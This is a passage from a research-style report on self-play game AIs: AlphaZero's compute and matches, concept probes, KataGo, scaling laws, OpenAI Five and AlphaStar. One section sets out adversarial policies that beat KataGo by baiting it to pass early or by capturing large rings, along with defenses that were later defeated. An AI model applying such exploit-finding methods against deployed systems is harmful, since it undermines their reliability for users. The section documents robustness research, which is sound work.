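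| | Chess | Shogi | Go (2017 preprint) | Go (2018 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent overtaken | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to overtake it | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Training steps by then | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 | 74,000 |
| Self-play chip-hours by then | 20,000 | under 10,000 | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| Length of the whole run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours | 13 days |
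| Games in the whole run | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million | 140 million |
| The same games in years of human play | 12,000 | 6,600 | 5,800 | 38,000 |

The 20,000 chip-hours of self-play for chess would have taken one chip about 2.3 years, or about seven months on the four-chip machine that AlphaZero used in its matches. By the time it overtook Stockfish, AlphaZero had played roughly 19 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many.

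Tord Romstad, who co-created Stockfish, called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" because of the hardware behind it. Doggers printed his full comment in *AlphaZero Chess*. The criticism is fair if the figure is meant to show how efficiently the method learns, and later open rebuilds succeeded with far less hardware. But DeepMind had 5,000 chips, so anyone who wanted to test the program before it passed Stockfish would have had only four hours.

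The times also depend on how good the existing programs were. Shogi is more complex than chess, yet AlphaZero overtook Elmo in half the time it needed to overtake Stockfish. The best shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions, whereas chess programs had been improving for twenty years since Deep Blue.

The Go training run lasted 34 hours according to the preprint and 13 days according to the *Science* paper. Yamashita (2019) asked in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer-Go mailing list, whether the change was a typo. That seems unlikely, because the figures within each paper are consistent. In the preprint, the 8 hours and the 34 hours both work out to about 20,600 training steps an hour. In the *Science* paper, the 30 hours and the 13 days both work out to between 2,200 and 2,500.

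The papers therefore probably describe two different runs. The later run played 200 games for every training step, compared with 30 in the earlier one. It passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps but needed about 15 million games, three times as many. The finished programs did about equally well against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, winning 60% and 61% of their games under different time limits. The same method took either 8 or 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, depending on how DeepMind set up the run.

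### The chess match and the rematch

In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 100-game matches in chess, shogi and Go, played at one minute per move. In chess it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In shogi it beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

AlphaZero won while searching far fewer positions per second than its opponents. In chess it searched 80,000, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and in shogi 40,000, compared with 35 million for Elmo. Both opponents used alpha-beta search, which looks through moves and replies but skips any line that provably cannot change the choice of move. They judged the resulting positions with fast formulas built from features that people had chosen. A neural network can judge a position better, but it takes much longer,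 and earlier chess programs with neural networks could not compete.

Silver and colleagues suggest that the type of search made the difference. Alpha-beta search assumes the best move for each side at every turn, so a single badly misjudged position can determine its choice of move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out.

Romstad thought the chess result meant little. Stockfish normally varies how much time it spends on each position, but the fixed minute per move prevented this. The version was a year old. It ran with far more parallel threads than its developers had properly tested, and its hash table, which stores positions it has already analyzed, was much too small for so many threads. He expected many more draws under more normal conditions.

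Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, also objected, believing that AlphaZero had run on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. In fact, AlphaZero played the match on one machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish used 64 threads. The 5,000 chips were used only for training.

The *Science* paper addressed most of these objections with a rematch of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same setup as in the engine championship. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) reports that it also had tables of perfect endgame play and 32 gigabytes of hash memory, up from one gigabyte in the preprint. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

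Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%, and by the Elo formula its lead shrank from about 100 points to about 52. AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong library of opening moves. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, though McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that it lost with a thirtieth. In shogi, it won 91% of its games against Elmo on equal time and 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

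AlphaZero and Stockfish could not run on identical hardware, because AlphaZero was designed for TPUs, which Stockfish could not use. According to Silver and colleagues, one first-generation TPU runs a network about as fast as a high-end graphics card. AlphaZero's machine was therefore powerful, but much less so than a supercomputer.

*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, describes AlphaZero as far ahead of Stockfish after nine hours of training. It was far ahead in wins, 155 to 6, but much less so in rating, where it led by 52 Elo points. Even allowing for the many draws between strong chess programs, which compress the Elo scale, that lead is modest. It is less than half of what faster computers alone had added on the Swedish rating list in 2008. AlphaZero would therefore be a fairly small step on a yearly chart of the best chess programs.

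Chess programmers have since combined the two approaches. In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave it a small neural network that ordinary processors can run quickly, and in 2023 they removed the last of the hand-written formula for judging positions. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search. It has won most of the major engine championships since 2020, often ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody can play today's Stockfish against it. But Stockfish has gained several hundred rating points since the version that lost the rematch, which is many times the lead AlphaZero had in that match.

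### When human chess concepts appear in the network

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know when AlphaZero began to represent ideas that human chess players use. A rating doesn't show what a program has learned, so they examined AlphaZero's chess network at many checkpoints in a run of one million training steps.

For this study, a concept was anything that a program could compute from a position. Examples are whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, how freely the pieces can move, and Stockfish 8's overall score for the position. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer of the network produced for each position. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, they then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the concept. They kept the probe simple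 by pushing most of the weights to zero, so an accurate probe suggests that the network has already computed most of what is needed to determine the concept.

They tested the probes on positions that they had not used for fitting. For concepts with a range of values, they measured accuracy as

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

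so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board and to random numbers in place of concepts.

Many concepts became detectable in the network during the same early part of training. The probe for Stockfish's score had very low accuracy at first, began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and leveled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onward, its r² was above 0.75 in the middle of the network. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also tracked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win, and how its choice of opening moves changed. The times in this table assume the pace of the 2017 chess run.

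| Training steps | Approximate time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | 8–23 minutes | The network learned most of what it would know about the value of the pieces |
| 25,000–60,000 | 19–46 minutes | It adopted standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onward | 25 minutes onward | King safety, threats and mobility began to affect its estimates |
| 128,000 | 1 hour 39 minutes | Its piece values were close to those in chess books |

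Kramnik's impressions fit this order. Before seeing the measurements, he studied random samples of 100 games between successive checkpoints. He found that the 16,000-step version lost because it misvalued pieces in complicated positions, a weakness that the 32,000-step version no longer had. The 64,000-step version handled king safety better, and by 128,000 steps the program was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

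For about 25,000 training steps, the network gave all twenty possible first moves roughly equal probability. Within the next 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run, it fully adopted 1.e4, the advance of the king's pawn by two squares. Broader knowledge developed more slowly. The probe for Stockfish's score took more than ten times as many steps to go from its first substantial improvement to its plateau.

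Playing strength was also rising fast in this period. In games at about one second per move, the 64,000-step checkpoint was around 350 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step one, a gain of about 11 points per 1,000 steps. The 128,000-step checkpoint was only 120 to 150 points stronger than the 64,000-step one, or about 2 points per 1,000 steps. Three checkpoints are too few to show the shape of the curve between them, so we can't tell from these results whether concepts arrive more abruptly than the rating rises. But a lot can change between two widely spaced tests. Someone who tested only at 16,000 and 64,000 steps, about 37 minutes apart, would have seen the program go from misjudging the value of its pieces to knowing standard openings and attacking the king well.

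The details varied from run to run. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two respected replies at the third move. Two of four training runs ended with a preference of around 90% for one reply, while the other two strongly preferred the alternative. Grandmasters consider the replies about equally good, so we can infer little about strength from this difference. But it means that even a developer who has watched one entire run cannot predict every preference that will emerge in the next.

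The probes show that the network contains information about a concept, or at least about something that usually occurs alongside it, but not that the network uses it. Some concepts, many of them to do with pawns, never became readable. The probes can also find only concepts that someone has already defined. To find others, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) identified features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, extracted new concepts from the network and checked that another AI program could learn them. It then had four of the world's top grandmasters study example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

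### How general AlphaZero was

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and their inputs and outputs were incompatible, so none could play another game. The chess network chose among 4,672 encoded moves on an 8 by 8 board, and the shogi network among 11,259 on a 9 by 9 board. In shogi, players can also return captured pieces to the board as their own, but the chess network had no input for captured pieces and no output for such moves. Each run started from random weights, so training on chess did not help AlphaZero learn shogi.

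AlphaZero is a general method, because the same training procedure can produce experts at different tasks, but it is not a general system, which would perform many tasks with the same weights. The network trained on chess became superhuman at chess but had no ability at shogi or Go. Before each run, people had to supply the game's exact rules and decide how to encode its positions and moves.

In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggest that the method might master any game of perfect information, in which both players can see everything. They also acknowledge that highly skilled AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

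DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched using a learned model of what follows from each action instead of the game's rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. MuZero still received the list of legal moves for the current position, and the real game still determined who had won.

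## KataGo and other open rebuilds: cost, predictability and unexpected defeats

DeepMind published how AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero worked but released neither program, so other programmers rebuilt them from the papers. The best-known rebuilds for Go are Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. All three started from random moves and learned through self-play, and anyone can download their code and trained networks. Outsiders could therefore work out what the training cost, check whether its results were predictable, and look for ways to beat the finished programs.

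### What the speed cost

Leela Zero relied on volunteers' graphics processors (GPUs) rather than a data center, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes, and its training took several years.

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, by contrast, trained for 16 days on 2,000 GPUs. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that it became superhuman after nine days, based on a comparison with an earlier prototype. That prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, with 50 seconds per move while the humans had unlimited time. The prototype also beat the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. By the end of the run, the new network was winning about 60% of its games against the prototype.

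David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, created KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. Both programs trained on Nvidia V100 GPUs, so their training compute is easy to compare.

| | Leela Zero | ELF OpenGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Volunteers' computers | 2,000 GPUs | About 27 GPUs |
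| Time to the final network | Several years | 13–14 days | 19 days |
| Total work for one GPU | Not known exactly | 74 years | 1.4 years |
| Self-play games | Not known exactly | About 20 million | 4.2 million |
| Strength | Later networks well above ELF OpenGo | Above a prototype that beat professionals 20–0 | Won 60–64% of games against ELF OpenGo |

Wu estimates that KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, but this comparison is rough. Bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's training, and the project later borrowed training data from ELF OpenGo's networks. Wu did not count the computing power used to generate that data.

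The computing time used to train AlphaZero is also uncertain. Wu estimates that its Go training took 41 chip-years, the equivalent of one Google chip running for 41 years. With 5,000 chips generating games, the 34 hours in DeepMind's preprint would come to about 19 chip-years, and the 13 days in the *Science* paper to about 178.

This table shows how long ELF OpenGo's and KataGo's training would take on different hardware if the work could be divided perfectly.

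| GPUs | ELF OpenGo's training | KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 years | 1.4 years |
| 27 | 2.7 years | 19 days |
| 2,000 | 13–14 days | 6 hours |

It is optimistic to assume that training time falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, because self-play has to happen partly in sequence. The next games are only better if the network has already learned from the last ones. Still, a hobbyist with one GPU would need well over a year to take KataGo's method from random moves to ELF OpenGo's level, while a company with thousands of GPUs might need less than a day. According to Wu, several people have trained KataGo from nothing to the lower level of a strong amateur within days on a single GPU.

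### Where KataGo's savings came from

KataGo played almost as many games as AlphaGo Zero played in three days, so it saved computation mostly by using less on each game. It began with a small network of six residual blocks and moved to larger ones as training went on, reaching ELF OpenGo's size of 20 blocks only after a week. It also searched less on most moves.

The reduced search resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's method between playing many games and searching deeply. A game of Go supplies hundreds of examples of good moves but only one result, so a network needs many games to learn to predict winners, even if they are played slightly worse. Learning which moves to play requires deep searches, because a shallow search rarely picks a different move from the network's first choice. KataGo ran a full search of 600 simulations (later 1,000) on a random quarter of its turns and a quick one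 of 100 (later 200) on the rest, and trained only on the turns with full searches.

Another improvement gave the network more to learn from each result. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the loss alone doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo therefore also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board, so an error in one corner produces a correction for that area.

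A third change helped the network use information from the whole board. The layers in these networks combine information from neighboring points, so information from the far side of the board takes many layers to reach a given point. At several places in the network, KataGo computes averages and maximums over the entire board and feeds them back to every point.

Wu measured each technique by leaving it out of a two-day run and calculating how much longer training would take to reach the same strength. The varied search sped up training by a factor of 1.37, the score and ownership predictions by 1.65, and the whole-board information by 1.60. With three other changes, the factors multiply to about 9. The full gap between KataGo and ELF OpenGo is more than five times that. Wu attributes some of the remainder to differences in engineering and suspects that the short runs understate the gains,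 since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended.

Some of these ideas would work in other games, but the ownership predictions and a set of hand-written inputs about Go tactics would not. Those two reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of about 2.6. AlphaZero's training therefore needed so much compute partly because AlphaZero was so general and partly because it was an early version of the method.

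### Forecasting strength from small runs

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones looked for a scaling law in self-play, meaning a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so its difficulty is easy to adjust.

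Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and had every pair on the same board size play 1,024 games, about 700 million in total. Training took about 500 hours of GPU time and the games another 100. Together, that is about one-twentieth of the GPU time KataGo's run used.

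Each run produced an S-shaped curve. The program played randomly for a while, improved, and then leveled off. Jones took the best rating that any run had reached at each amount of training compute and fitted straight lines to the results. With rounded values, the rising part is

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · b − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, b is the width of the board, and a rating of 0 means perfect play. Ten times the compute adds 510 points. A board one step wider costs 430 points, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times the compute. The formula puts perfect play at 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations on the 8 by 8 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the 9 by 9 board.

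When Jones fitted the curves only to smaller boards, they accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially with each board size added to the fit. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when a network discovered some key idea about the game, but found no such jumps. Hex has very simple rules, though, and Jones warns that other games may behave differently.

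Predictable progress can still be fast. Strength in this formula depends on the logarithm of compute, so a program that follows it on fixed hardware gains as much between minute 6 and minute 60 as between hour 1 and hour 10. Someone who had the formula would know what to expect after the first hour, but testing the program only at the start and the next morning would still show an enormous change.

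Jones also found that on the 9 by 9 board, ten times the training compute let a program reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search during play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) shows that a curve fitted to Jones's data accurately extrapolates how strong a trained network becomes as its search grows. A developer could in principle test a network with small searches and estimate how strong it would be with large ones.

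### Where the forecasts break down

The slope of such a curve does not carry over from one game to another. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They describe strength by a number γ, defined so that the odds between two players are the ratio of their γ values. The Elo rating is then 400 · log₁₀(γ), up to a constant. They found that

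γ ∝ C^0.55

in both games, for networks of the best size for each amount of compute. Ten times the compute therefore adds 400 × 0.55, or 220, Elo points. In Hex it adds more than twice as many. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks could be responsible.

Neumann and Gros also compared AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with the trend they found in Connect Four and Pentago. Under that trend, both programs had much smaller networks than would be best for the compute they used. If the trend holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros leave open whether it does, because Go and chess are far more complex and DeepMind used a different type of network.

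Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that strength in checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so there was still room to improve. The likely cause is that players in these games remove pieces until few are left, so the same nearly empty positions come up repeatedly in training. The largest Oware networks learned these easy endings better than the smaller networks did, but lost much of what they had learned about openings. A forecast based on the smaller networks would have been wrong, because nothing in their results pointed to the decline.

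Single runs also progress less smoothly than the curves. Jones's curve follows the best result from any run, so it leaves out the bad stretches of individual runs. When Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo against fixed opponents, its strength swung widely from one checkpoint to another. Ratings based on games between successive checkpoints hid some of these swings. They rose almost continuously, and they rose more when the researchers compared checkpoints at shorter intervals, although the networks were the same. A rating that compared each checkpoint with the whole pool showed the program getting worse between training steps 300,000 and 400,000.

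Other easy measurements can also be poor guides to playing strength. Facebook AI (2019) reported that ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional players' moves stopped rising after less than 10% of the training time, while its strength kept growing. In Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found that a network's error on positions with known answers poorly predicted how well it played.

A good forecast therefore needs many small runs similar to the large one, and a reliable scale of strength. In Hex, Jones could do hundreds of runs and use a perfect player as a fixed reference. Neumann and Gros used programs that solve Connect Four perfectly and Pentago almost perfectly. Full-size Go has no perfect player. Someone with curves from small Go networks in 2017 might have predicted how quickly AlphaGo Zero would improve on its earlier versions, but would still have needed games against people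 to know when it would pass the champions.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is far stronger than any human in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested it against an opponent trained only to beat it.

Their program, called an adversary, started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first opponents were early, weak checkpoints that did not search, and it moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

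The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the game end while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had turned off its options for human-style play, though some people thought it was just following the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting. The researchers then blocked early passing, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

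A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. This adversary also beat the original KataGo, even when KataGo used far more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

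The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search helps, but not enough to make the program safe from this attack.

The attack uses Go's basic rule of capture, which removes a group of stones from the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger and estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

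The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle that Elo ratings cannot describe.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Shin Jinseo, by contrast, received a two-stone head start in his deciding win over KataGo in July 2026.

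Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should almost never beat either program. People did much better, perhaps because they could adapt to each opponent. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the method, and others have since used it against ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

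### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that used a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 simulations per move. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

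Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after another year of training and tried two others.

One defense was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually in well over 95% of games when it had enough search.

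The other was to replace the network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's layers, which work on neighboring points, learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it uses a lot of search.

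New adversaries beat all three. Each defender in this table used 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defense | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of the ring. The variations are subtle to a person, who can defend against one about as easily as another, but the programs' defenses against one version did not carry over well to the next. The researchers also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. That adversary, trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 simulations per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

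The defenses partly worked. The original KataGo lost 82% of its games even with a million simulations, whereas the version from the nine-round contest lost 42% with far fewer. Another adversary won 81% of its games against that version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against one fixed attack takes little compute. Finding enough different attacks to train on is harder, and in the nine-round contest it took 18 times as much compute as the defense.

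Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. Self-play gives a program little incentive to build rings or attack them, because its opponent is equally strong and has the same blind spots. The researchers suggest training against a varied group of opponents, or using methods that look for strategies no opponent can exploit.

### Does the weakness matter in ordinary play?

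One can reply that these positions hardly ever occur in real games, and KataGo's history supports this. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. A person who wants the best move in a normal game can still trust KataGo over any human.

But the positions are rare only because players don't normally aim for them. Once the attack was public, people could learn and repeat it, and a program's record in ordinary games didn't show how often it would lose to them. "Superhuman" accurately describes a Go program's results against opponents who are trying to play well, but an opponent can beat the program without being better at Go. Finding such an opponent took 14% of the compute that had gone into training KataGo by then, or about four times as much as KataGo had originally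 needed to overtake ELF OpenGo. A tester who had little compute, or who relied on matches against strong players, would probably have missed the weakness.

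## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy: games where self-play took longer or needed human data

There is a theoretical reason to expect self-play to work in two-player zero-sum games such as Go, chess and shogi, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Between 2018 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta tried it in three very different games: Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five; StarCraft II, a real-time war game; and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Training for Dota 2 took months, and the best agents for the other two games relied on records of human play.

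### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods converge to such a strategy, and that with enough computing power and memory they could in principle solve any finite game of this kind. The program doesn't need to study people, because no opponent, human or otherwise, can beat that strategy on average.

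In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick one of the three moves at random, with equal probability. It breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who always plays rock, so it is safe but does not take advantage of bad players.

Naive self-play may never find this strategy. If each new version of a program learns only to beat the version before it, and version 1 always plays rock, then version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so a rating based on those games would keep rising, even though version 4 is identical to version 1.

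Fictitious self-play, based on an idea from 1951, avoids this by training each version against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. If the first version plays rock, the best reply is paper, which is also the best reply to an equal mixture of rock and paper. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the program changes its move whenever there is a tie, it then plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The totals for the three moves never differ by more than two, so after 300 versions each move makes up about a third of the mixture. The individual versions still cycle through the moves, but the mixture approaches the equilibrium, as it does in every two-player zero-sum game, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues.

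Hidden information makes the equilibrium harder to reach. A Go player loses nothing by announcing a good move in advance, but in a game with hidden information or simultaneous moves, opponents can exploit a predictable player. A good strategy often has to mix several moves in the right proportions. AlphaZero's kind of tree search is not sound in these games, so researchers need other methods. Even so, self-play programs have beaten professionals at two-player poker.

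The guarantee does not hold with more than two players. In a two-player game, an opponent who departs from the equilibrium can only help the other side. But in a three-player game, one player's mistake can hurt a second player and benefit the third, so an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the person using it. There can also be several incompatible equilibria. For example, it is best to drive on whichever side of the road everyone else uses. Self-play could settle on either side, and more computing power would not reveal which one people use. Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee, as it did in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

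### OpenAI Five: ten months of Dota 2

In Dota 2, each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained five copies of one network to play as a team. Each copy made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Bakhtin and colleagues count this version of Dota 2 as a two-player zero-sum game because the five copies shared all their information.

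OpenAI Five did not use tree search. Its training made an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than the network had predicted. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older versions, so that it wouldn't lose the ability to handle a variety of opponents.

It is hard to tell from a single win or loss which of 20,000 decisions were good, so members of the team used their knowledge of the game to add smaller rewards. Each hero received 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks, and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. Early in a game, 833 units of gold were worth as much to a hero as victory, before adjustments for what teammates and opponents had earned. In a smaller experiment, a network rewarded only for winning still learned to beat a simple hand-written program, but much more slowly.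 The extra rewards greatly reduced the training needed, though the experiment was too small to show whether the network could have become a champion without them.

OpenAI also simplified the game. Its program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided what to buy and which abilities to improve. The network received data directly from the game instead of images of the screen. OpenAI (2019) reports that the company also tried training with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the top 5% of players with the new ones, but was not improving fast enough to play them at a professional level in time for its match against the world champions.

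The main training run began on 30 June 2018 and lasted ten months, with 180 days of actual training. OpenAI puts the total at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years per day. The games ran at about half their normal speed, so reaching that rate required running well over 100,000 of them at once. Engineers adapted the existing weights whenever the game or the network changed, more than twenty times in all, instead of starting again.

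| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | A team of Dota 2 commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

According to OpenAI, the main difference between the August losses and the April victory was eight times as much training compute. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, a lead of about 1,200 Elo points. These figures overstate the improvement somewhat, because the games used the newer rules, which the August version had never trained on.

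OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Without the abandoned games, the program still won 99.0%. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

The ten months include much trial and error. From May to July 2019, OpenAI trained a second network from random weights, using the final versions of the game and the training method throughout. Some time between days 33 and 42, its rating passed that of the version that beat OG. After two months and about a fifth of the compute used to update the first network, it won over 98% of its games against the first. Two months is therefore a better comparison with AlphaGo Zero's three days than ten months, which measures the whole project.

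### AlphaStar: human games and a league of opponents

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar chose among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Random exploration is nearly hopeless. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft. To discover that aircraft can be good, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, almost entirely by chance.

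Vinyals and colleagues therefore started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They trained networks to imitate these players, and imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked humans. They then improved the networks through self-play, but penalized them when their choices moved too far from those of the imitation network. In some games, AlphaStar also earned extra reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player had.

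To prevent cycling, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league with three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat everyone in the league, including old versions of themselves.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as new opponents and ended up with almost 900. Main agents played half of their games against opponents chosen by difficulty. The chance of choosing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the share of games the agent won against that opponent and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an agent that beat three opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time would play none of these games against the first, 4% against the second and 96% against the third.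 An agent therefore could not make up for a weakness against one opponent by repeatedly beating easy ones.

A smaller experiment showed why this mattered. Agents trained by naive self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also trained against difficult past opponents. But against the past version of themselves that was hardest to beat, the naive agents won an average of 46% of games, compared with 71% for the other agents. The naive agents had forgotten how to beat some of their predecessors, which barely showed in their Elo rating.

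Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPUs. DeepMind then tested AlphaStar anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view at once.

| Version | Standing among ranked human players |
|---|---|
| After imitating human games | Above 84% |
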